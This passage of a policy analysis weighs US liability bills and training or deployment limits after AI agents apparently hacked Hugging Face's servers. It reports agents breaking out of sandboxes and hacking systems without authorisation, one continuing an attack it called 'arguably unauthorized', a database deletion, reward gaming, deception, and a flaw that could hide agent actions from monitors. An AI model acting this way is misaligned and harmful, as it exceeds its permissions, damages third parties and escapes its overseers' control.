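The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. It also lets a victim sue over losses of at least $5,000, according to Dickinson Wright. As far as anyone knows, nobody at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's servers in July. The agents entered them on their own, but prosecutors can't charge an agent. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned in an interview quoted by Stanciuc that an agent might do what would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

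Weil's warning is more convincing for criminal law than for civil law. A victim suing for negligence has to show that the company was careless, but not that it intended harm. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told an October event in Washington, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company" (quoted in Keith, *Panel*, 2026). Baker McKenzie notes that a California law also stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

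It is harder to say which company should be sued. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that the law hasn't settled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions. Speakers at the October event said open-source models add to the difficulty, because several parties may have modified a model before it does any damage.

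A policy that depends on lawsuits also needs somebody willing to sue. Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff, but its chief executive had thanked OpenAI. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI under California's laws on computer access and unfair competition. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI has responded by pointing to its technical report, its slower development and a model it held back. These reflect well on OpenAI's conduct after the attack, but they are weak evidence of whether it was careful beforehand.

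### The proposals and their targets

Senators gave different explanations for the break-ins at a subcommittee hearing on 30 September. Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, treated agents as products that companies had made recklessly. His Republican colleagues Rick Scott and Joni Ernst talked mostly about keeping up with China, an argument against new limits whatever caused the break-ins. Democrats blamed reliance on voluntary promises and asked for mandatory safety standards.

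The bills and drafts cover an even wider range. Most of the descriptions below come from Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

| Proposal | Status | Target | Implied cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley, Murphy) | Announced 1 October; some reports say introduced | Users and deployers who run agents, and developers | Reckless design or reckless use |
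| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Draft, 7 October | Mainly developers | A risky product, even if its maker was careful |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte) | Introduced in June | Training, release and internal use | Developers that nobody outside checks |
| Trahan's rewrite of it | Reported draft | The same, with more scrutiny of AI that builds AI | The same, plus too little human involvement in AI research |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu) | Proposed | Systems already running | Companies unable to stop their own systems |
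| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer) | Proposed | Deployers | Insecure use of agents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Introduced in September | Training and release | Models too powerful to control |
| Anthropic's bill | Private draft | Release and use | Extreme risks that developers haven't tested for |

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report incidents and submit to independent audits. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power might have been useless in July, because the attack did limited financial harm and OpenAI didn't know its agents were responsible until it was over. The bill's reporting rules might have helped more if they had brought the May warnings to an official's attention.

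Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the bill she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that her version would override only less strict state laws. It would also make developers disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

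The Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain a way to shut their systems down, and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order them to use it after certain catastrophic incidents. A shutdown mechanism helps only if someone knows there is a reason to use it, and OpenAI did not realise the agents were its own until days after Hugging Face had locked them out.

The Sanders–Casar bill would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. The models that attacked Hugging Face would already qualify if any one of these abilities were enough, but perhaps no model would yet qualify if it had to meet every criterion.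 Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the bill, also plans a separate bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards.

Anthropic's draft sets a much higher threshold for government action. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. The largest developers would also face regular outside reviews, and reviewers who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it. The bill would regulate Anthropic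 itself, so the company has an interest in keeping the power to block models narrow and in overriding some state laws, as the bill would do.

In the Senate, Republicans John Thune, the party's leader there, and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would create a duty of care for developers and let the government block unsafe releases. They had not published a text by mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Cruz said the talks were about biological or nuclear threats, which are closer to malicious use than to anything OpenAI's agents did in July.

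### The AI Agent Accountability Act

A bill from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy would extend the hacking law to the developers who make agents and the operators, whether businesses or individual users, who run them. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the senators have introduced the bill, while Dickinson Wright says only that they announced it.

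According to MeriTalk, the Act would cover operators who knowingly run an AI agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. An operator would have to know it was running an agent, but apparently wouldn't have to intend a break-in. This would remove the main obstacle in the present law.

It is less clear whether the user or the agent has to be reckless. MeriTalk's wording applies "reckless" to the agent, but its article *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley as writing in the Washington Post that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent to find a rival's wholesale prices and it breaks into the rival's server. Under Hawley's wording, the shopkeeper would probably not be liable if he had used an ordinary product with its normal settings, but probably would be if he had seen the agent guess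 passwords the week before and let it continue. If courts looked at the agent's conduct instead, its reasoning could become evidence against him. For example, one of OpenAI's agents called the July attack "arguably unauthorized" but continued with it.

A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know of an agent's hacking capabilities and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, even if it did not foresee the particular attack. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own Critical rating would establish that it knew of those capabilities. The rule would also give developers less reason to avoid testing, because a developer that had not tested its model might still have had reason to know, for instance if rivals had published results for similar models.

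Courts would probably have to decide what "reasonable safeguards" means. In negligence cases, American judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a developer's hacking tests carry a 2% chance each year of a break-in that would cost outsiders $500 million. Round-the-clock monitoring that cost $3 million a year and halved the chance would save outsiders an average of $5 million a year, so leaving it out would look unreasonable. A further safeguard that cost $40 million and halved the chance again would save only $2.5 million a year, so a court would be less likely to demand it.

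By this standard, OpenAI would have struggled to defend its decision to let a test continue after the alert on 27 June, since stopping it would have been a small burden. Anthropic would have struggled too, because either it or Irregular could easily have checked whether the test computers had internet access.

*Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (Hawthorne, 2026) notes that company leaders have recently said even the most sophisticated safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorised actions. A developer could use this to argue that a safeguard was reasonable even though it failed. A prosecutor could reply that if no safeguard is good enough, the reasonable thing is not to run the agent.

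The Act is also narrow. Replit's agent deleted a database it had permission to use, which isn't hacking in the usual sense. At the invented bank, the agent misused a password, but only on the bank's own computers, so the Act would probably do little for the 1,100 customers.

### Whether liability limits training

Hawley predicts that developers would "pay a little bit more attention to the development and training of these models" if they were liable. Whether they would also train fewer models depends partly on the type of liability.

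The CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the act's aim as making it easier for third parties to sue. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that this kind of rule affects how much of a risky activity people do, as well as how carefully they do it. In the example above, monitoring still leaves a 1% chance of a $500 million loss, or $5 million a year on average. Suppose the tests are worth $6 million a year to the developer. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, it would pay $3 million for monitoring, owe nothing more if a court found that reasonable, and keep testing. Under the CLAIM Act, if it covered such tests, the developer would also expect to pay the $5 million. The total of $8 million would be more than the tests are worth, so it would stop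 testing.

Liability alone is more likely to change safeguards and the riskiest experiments than to stop a developer from training its next frontier model. If that model is worth $10 billion, the developer would need to expect 20 break-ins costing it $500 million each before liability made training unprofitable. A disaster large enough to change the decision might also cost more than the company owned, and the company would not have to pay the excess.

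Some features of the Hawley–Murphy bill could make it work more like a training limit. Executives can't use company profits to avoid a prison sentence, and Murphy says the heads of big AI companies would have to "develop responsibly or face prison time". Speakers at the October event were more cautious and warned against assuming that a developer has criminal intent because its agent broke the law. The bill would also let federal and state attorneys general ask a court to block operators and developers who commit or attempt hacking offences. OpenAI's agents began breaking out during training in May, so a judge could perhaps have stopped that run under such a law.

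The third possibility is to require insurance. The October speakers discussed copying the Price-Anderson Act, which requires American nuclear operators to insure against accidents. AI would be hard to insure because the technology changes quickly and many companies' systems may share the same flaw, so insurers could face claims from all of them at once. If Congress required developers to have insurance and no insurer would sell it, the requirement would amount to a ban.

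### Old proposals and a new event

The July attack led to proposals aimed at users, deployers, developers' finances, releases, internal use and training. This is strong evidence against the idea that each kind of disaster produces its own kind of rule. If it did, the attack should have led mainly to training limits or to security standards for internal tests.

Politicians' existing goals are a better guide to Washington's response. Senator Mark Warner introduced his AI AGENT Act on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role, and cited the attack when he announced it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). He had already released a draft on 29 June. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) describes it as consumer protection for online shopping. For example, an Amazon customer could choose her own agent to manage her purchases, and Amazon's assistant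 would have to put her interests first. These may be good rules, but they would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from leaving their sandbox.

Others had also started early. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), published in June, describes a discussion draft that already included audits and incident reports. That same month, Anthropic published the framework behind its bill. Hawley had sponsored a product liability bill for AI in 2025. Birkland found a similar pattern in the response to 11 September 2001, when Congress passed measures that their supporters had wanted for years.

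The attack still made some difference. The Hawley–Murphy bill deals with the problem of intent that the break-ins had exposed, and it would have been unlikely if no agent had ever hacked anybody. Each camp's remedy also fits its explanation. Hawley talks about faulty products and proposes liability, while Sanders and Casar define the danger by what a model can do and propose a pause. Stone's theory explains this better as advocacy than as diagnosis, because a politician can choose the explanation that suits a remedy. Bills are also easy to propose. A law that had survived votes and lobbying would be stronger evidence of how blame shapes regulation, but no such law had passed yet.

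### The midterms and the new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majority at at least 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate. According to Crowell & Moring, 56% of respondents in one exit poll called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote.

That figure is limited evidence about rogue agents because the question combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose because they use so much electricity and water. Voters also approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centers. A voter angry about her electricity bill and one who wanted America to beat China could both have called the issue crucial, then voted for different parties. The poll can't show how many people would have voted differently if the issue had not come up, or whether voters blamed developers,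 deployers or users for anything.

The midterms changed who will write and enforce the laws on AI. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat and wants federal safety standards with independent verification. Michigan's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Democrats also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, and the Hawley–Murphy bill would let state attorneys general bring cases.

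The new Congress meets in January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to start again. Trump, who has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation, can veto what it passes. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so on those early totals Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Even without a veto, a Senate bill usually needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster, which would take four Republicans. Hawley's support for liability and Obernolte's for audits therefore matter more than the size of the Democratic victory suggests, and a training ban with no Republican sponsor has little chance.

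In late November, the AI measure closest to passing was a set of export restrictions. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding them to the annual defence bill after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and chip sales to China. The restrictions would limit training only by Chinese developers, and they did not address agents or liability.

House members from both parties also launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to assess the causes quickly and inform Congress's response. That could give Congress an early account from someone other than the company involved. But the caucus would depend on what its contacts chose to tell it, and after July even OpenAI needed more than a month to publish a full account.

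## Effects of deployment limits and training limits on AI timelines

Congress had not passed any of these bills, so estimates of how much limits on releasing or training models would delay progress are based on economic theory, arithmetic, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary pauses in 2026.

### Where each limit acts

Developers make models more capable by using more computing power (compute), finding better methods and collecting better data. Revenue and investment pay for all of this, and AI systems now do a growing share of the research. Deployment limits and training limits affect these inputs differently.

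| | Access limit | Deployment limit | Training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and experiments | Little effect | May free chips for research at first | Direct cut |
| Revenue and investment | Small loss | Loss that grows with time | Loss as existing models become outdated |
| Data from users | Small loss | No data from the withheld model | Data only from existing models |
| Internal use for research | Continues | Continues unless the rule covers it | Continues with existing models |

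A training limit acts fastest because developers have to change their work the day it takes effect. How much they have to change depends on the rule's wording. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other work that did not directly produce a public model. A cap on the size of a single training run could leave most of those experiments alone, but a cap on a developer's total research compute would not.

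A deployment limit acts more slowly than a training limit, by reducing the money available for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues warn that "even minor frictions in model deployment will slow revenue growth and further scaling". They also note that AI developers fund most of their spending with outside investment, not current revenue. A company can therefore survive a delayed release if investors expect it to sell the model later.

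While a company is barred from releasing a new model, it can use the chips that would have served that model's customers for research. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses half of them for research. A regulator bars it from releasing its new model but lets it keep selling the old one. The company moves 25,000 chips from customers to research, and from then on keeps three-quarters of its chips there. Because it earns less, its total stock of chips doubles each year instead of tripling.

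| | Research chips without the ban | Research chips with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 50,000 | 75,000 |
| After one year | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| After two years | 450,000 | 300,000 |

The ban gives the company more compute for research in the first year than it would otherwise have had, but less in the second. A six-month ban might therefore speed up its research, especially if investors knew the ban would end.

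The effect of losing data from users is harder to estimate. A developer learns from deployment which real tasks its model fails at, and some researchers think most improvements in methods are really improvements in data. Employees can supply some of the same information by using the model at work, but they are mostly programmers and researchers, so their use would reveal less about how it handles a tax return or a medical question.

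Access limits have the least effect on timelines, because the developer can keep selling the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

### A short halt and lasting slower growth

Suppose an AI milestone needs 100 times as much training compute as today's largest run. If training compute grows fivefold each year, developers will reach the milestone in about 2.9 years, because 5^2.9 is about 100. These figures and the ones that follow are illustrative.

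| Growth in training compute | Years to the milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 2.9 | None |
| Threefold for one year, then fivefold | 3.2 | 4 months |
| None for six months, then fivefold | 3.4 | 6 months |
| Threefold a year throughout | 4.2 | 16 months |

Slower growth in compute can delay a milestone more than a complete six-month halt if the slowdown lasts long enough. If compute grew threefold a year, developers would lose as much time in about 19 months as they would in the halt. The delay also depends on how much compute the milestone needs. If it needed 1,000 times today's compute, lasting threefold growth would delay it by two years, while the halt would delay it by at most six months. If it needed less than about six times today's compute, the halt would delay it more.

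The fivefold rate is close to the historical trend. Epoch estimates that training compute for notable models has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, and that the world's AI computing capacity is growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If both rates continued, the largest training runs would need a growing share of the world's chips. Growth in training compute may therefore slow even without a law, in which case a legal limit would cause less delay than the historical trend suggests.

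A six-month halt may also delay a developer by less than six months. Chip factories and builders would presumably keep working, so the developer might be able to start a larger run after the halt than before it. If it could immediately start a run as large as it would have reached without the halt, it might lose very little time.

Better methods would reduce the delay too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If methods kept improving at that rate, and the milestone would need 100 times today's compute with today's methods, developers would reach it in 1.7 years. A six-month halt in compute growth would then delay the milestone by less than four months, and permanently slowing that growth to threefold a year would delay it by almost five.

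However, new methods may need large training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of method quality and compute. Suppose a law caps compute at 10 units and method quality improves from 10 to 100. Capability stays at 100, because compute is still the smaller number and 10 times 10 is 100. If the law then expires and compute rises to 100, capability jumps to 10,000. Under this formula, a training limit is very effective while it lasts, but much of the progress it held back could arrive suddenly when it ends, which could leave companies and governments less time to prepare safeguards than steady growth would.

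Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied a slowdown in compute growth caused by spending, not law. They forecast a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In their model, the horizon's growth rate changes in proportion to the growth rate of compute. If compute grew threefold a year instead of fivefold, it would double about a third fewer times each year, so a horizon that had doubled every four months would double about every six.

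They used OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030 and found longer delays for longer tasks and for higher reliability. Models will reach those milestones later, so more of the wait falls in the years of slow growth. This agrees with the simple arithmetic, but the rule is a strong assumption. It implies that models would stop improving if compute stopped growing, even though researchers could keep using their existing chips to look for better methods.

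### Models that developers keep for themselves

A developer can still use a model it cannot sell to write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next. Cunningham and colleagues describe a core feedback loop in which better models find better methods, which produce better models. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding work by AI grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. They also cite an Anthropic study of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

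Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. They calculate that the loop could sustain an acceleration without growth in chips or staff only if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released alongside its first programming agent. A 9% gain per point compounds to a fourfold increase over 16 points. To reach the 15% threshold, Claude would have had to make the engineers more than nine times as productive. The engineers probably overestimated the effect, which would put the true gain even further below 15%.

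How much a deployment limit slows a developer's research depends heavily on whether the gain is above the threshold. If the gain is 9%, AI helps with research but can't replace growth in chips, so a developer cut off from new customers would eventually slow down. Above 15%, the developer could keep accelerating with the chips it already had. A ban on sales would still cost it money, but might not slow its research much. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been rising and don't rule out that it could cross the threshold soon, although they stress that both numbers are uncertain. They also think AI progress might accelerate on narrow tasks, such as making code run faster, before AI gets much better at work with no clear measure of success.

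OpenAI has already released a model that it considers a serious aid to AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first externally released model to meet OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to its system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI had also been using the model internally. An internal model may have met the threshold earlier, since the claim covers only externally released models.

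Future models may stay inside the companies even without a law. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, that OpenAI and Anthropic staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories or to stop training more advanced ones. Either option would keep a dangerous product from the public, but only stopping training would directly slow the development of its successor. Exame also reports that a mathematician used a research version of Claude to help produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, and that the communities behind the proof-checking software Lean said they had verified it. If so, an unreleased model was already contributing to research at the highest level.

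A deployment limit would delay AI much more if it covered internal use, as SB 1047 would have done and the FRONTIER Act could. Such a limit would also be harder to enforce. Customers notice when a company starts selling a forbidden model, but an outside inspector would need access to the company's systems to see whether its engineers were using one.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their work in 2026, though neither stopped completely.

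| Company and action | Length | What had resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic froze changes to its training environments, April | About a month | Repaired environments returned to use |
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning after the July attack | Two weeks | Smaller runs, then larger ones |
| OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The run itself |
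| Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments, August | Several weeks | Most of them by 31 August |
| OpenAI paused frontier training and internal use, September | 11 days | Both, on 1 October |
| OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | A successor, GPT-6.2, on 17 November |
| Anthropic delayed a stage of pretraining, reported in November | Not public | Not public |

In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. Some of OpenAI's agents may have learned to break rules this way. In pretraining, the earlier stage, a model learns patterns from a large body of data.

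In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Immediately after the July attack, it had also stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

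The September pause restricted more of the research process. It covered reinforcement learning and the internal running of frontier models, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. They succeeded by finding new flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to restart. Training resumed without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that an earlier review had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not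 verified the repairs.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but scrapped it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that it was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond its task. OpenAI released its replacement, GPT-6.2, between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned release, depending on the intended day in October. That range is the closest thing to a public measure of the delay, but GPT-6.2 is a different model, and OpenAI might have released it in November anyway.

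Anthropic's actions show that a developer may pause without first being publicly blamed. During the April freeze, before anyone knew about the summer's break-ins, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the training environments it was using, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some rewarded cheating and others contained broken tasks. Anthropic may have lost a month of new environments while fixing them, but it probably recovered some of that time later, because a model learns little of value from a broken task. In February it had also discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards.

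Around the same time, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new product features. This slowed the business more directly than the research, although some researchers also left their usual training work to help.

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days after that article, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its own higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

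### Can anyone measure the delay?

Nobody outside the companies can measure the delay properly, because the companies have not published the schedules they would otherwise have followed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the timing of GPT-6 Astra's release was already unclear before OpenAI slowed its development. OpenAI has said that its security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that its new requirements slow the pace of releases. Both statements are plausible, but they also make the company look responsible, and neither gives the length of the delay.

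The known dates set some limits on the effect. If OpenAI held back its largest run from 20 July, the day it realised its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the hold lasted 39 days. The two-week and 11-day pauses total 25 days. At fivefold annual growth, training compute rises by about 12% in 25 days. Using the relationship between compute and capability in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, that increase adds about 0.7 points on the Epoch index, less than the difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. An effect that small would be hard to detect among the ordinary differences between models, and the true loss of compute was probably smaller because much of the work continued.

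Release dates are also a poor guide to the effects of a training pause because a model may finish training well before its release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 around the time it disclosed its training pause, but *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on LessWrong, suggests that the model had probably finished training some time before and was only going through release checks. If that is right, the August pauses would have delayed models due months later, and some of those models may still have been unreleased in December.

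OpenAI was still raising funds, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It had postponed its stock market listing until the following year, though Bloomberg does not attribute that to the pauses. A company that can raise money on this scale can afford to miss an October release. Because the pauses were short and voluntary, they are weak evidence of how investors would respond to a legal limit with no end date.

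### Caution without a ban

Liability can also slow a developer by making it spend more on precautions. One such precaution is OpenAI's new monitoring, which the company estimates takes about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored. If that applied to everything a developer did, it would need 120 chips to do the work that 100 did before. With compute growing fivefold a year, the developer would make up the difference in about six weeks.

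A fixed overhead of this kind causes a single delay, but an overhead that rises with each model has an effect like that of lasting slower growth. Suppose monitoring required extra compute equal to 20% of what a developer used for its own work this year, 40% next year and 80% the year after. If the developer's total compute grew fivefold each year, the compute left for its own work would grow by a factor of only 4.3 in the first year and 3.9 in the second. Capable models may well need more monitoring because they can do more damage and find more ways to hide it, but better AI could also reduce the compute that monitoring needs.

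OpenAI adopted its monitoring without a court order, so liability can't explain all of these costs. But a developer that expects lawsuits has a reason to keep paying for precautions after the public loses interest.

Liability also affects companies unevenly. A rich developer can pay for monitoring and lawyers, while a small one may stop building risky products. A foreign developer with no property in the United States might ignore an American judgment unless it wanted American customers.

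### Other developers and other countries

If one developer stops, its rivals can continue, so a rule that slowed every company would be much more likely to delay AI as a whole. Anthropic distinguishes between pacing inside a company, where managers put safety ahead of speed, and pacing across the whole field, which needs industry and government to coordinate. It supports a lawful and verifiable mechanism for pacing the field. It also has a commercial interest in a rule that slows every company, which would let it be careful without losing customers to OpenAI.

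A national halt has a similar weakness. Suppose American developers are four months ahead of their best foreign rival and American law halts them for six months. If the rival keeps its pace, it will catch up after four months and lead by two when the halt ends. The world's most capable model will be four months behind schedule. In this simple case, a country can delay the world's most capable model by no more than its own lead.

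A deployment limit could slow foreign developers who are not subject to it if they rely on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. They could not train on the answers of the leader's new models if the leader kept those models inside the company. OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Export restrictions on chips could slow foreign developers further.

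A training limit would stop open-weight developers from making a larger model, but people could keep adapting the weights already in circulation. A deployment limit might hurt these developers' business more, because once they publish the weights, they can't restrict dangerous functions to vetted users. They would have to withhold the model or sell access from their own servers, as OpenAI does. If only one country imposed the deployment limit, users there could still download weights published in another.

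A training limit might also lead developers to move abroad. A deployment limit gives them little reason to, because a country can apply its rules to anything sold there, wherever it was trained. A company could rent an existing data centre abroad within months, but building one on the scale of the largest American sites would take land, power and a great many chips. The American government could restrict exports of those chips or apply the training limit to American companies wherever they operated.

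Local politics can limit compute even when nobody has a view about who caused an AI disaster. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and of projects worth $85 billion over three years. Some developers probably built elsewhere, so the world lost less computing power than the cancelled projects would have provided. But if enough places refused data centres, compute would grow more slowly for years, which could delay AI more than any of the pauses of 2026.
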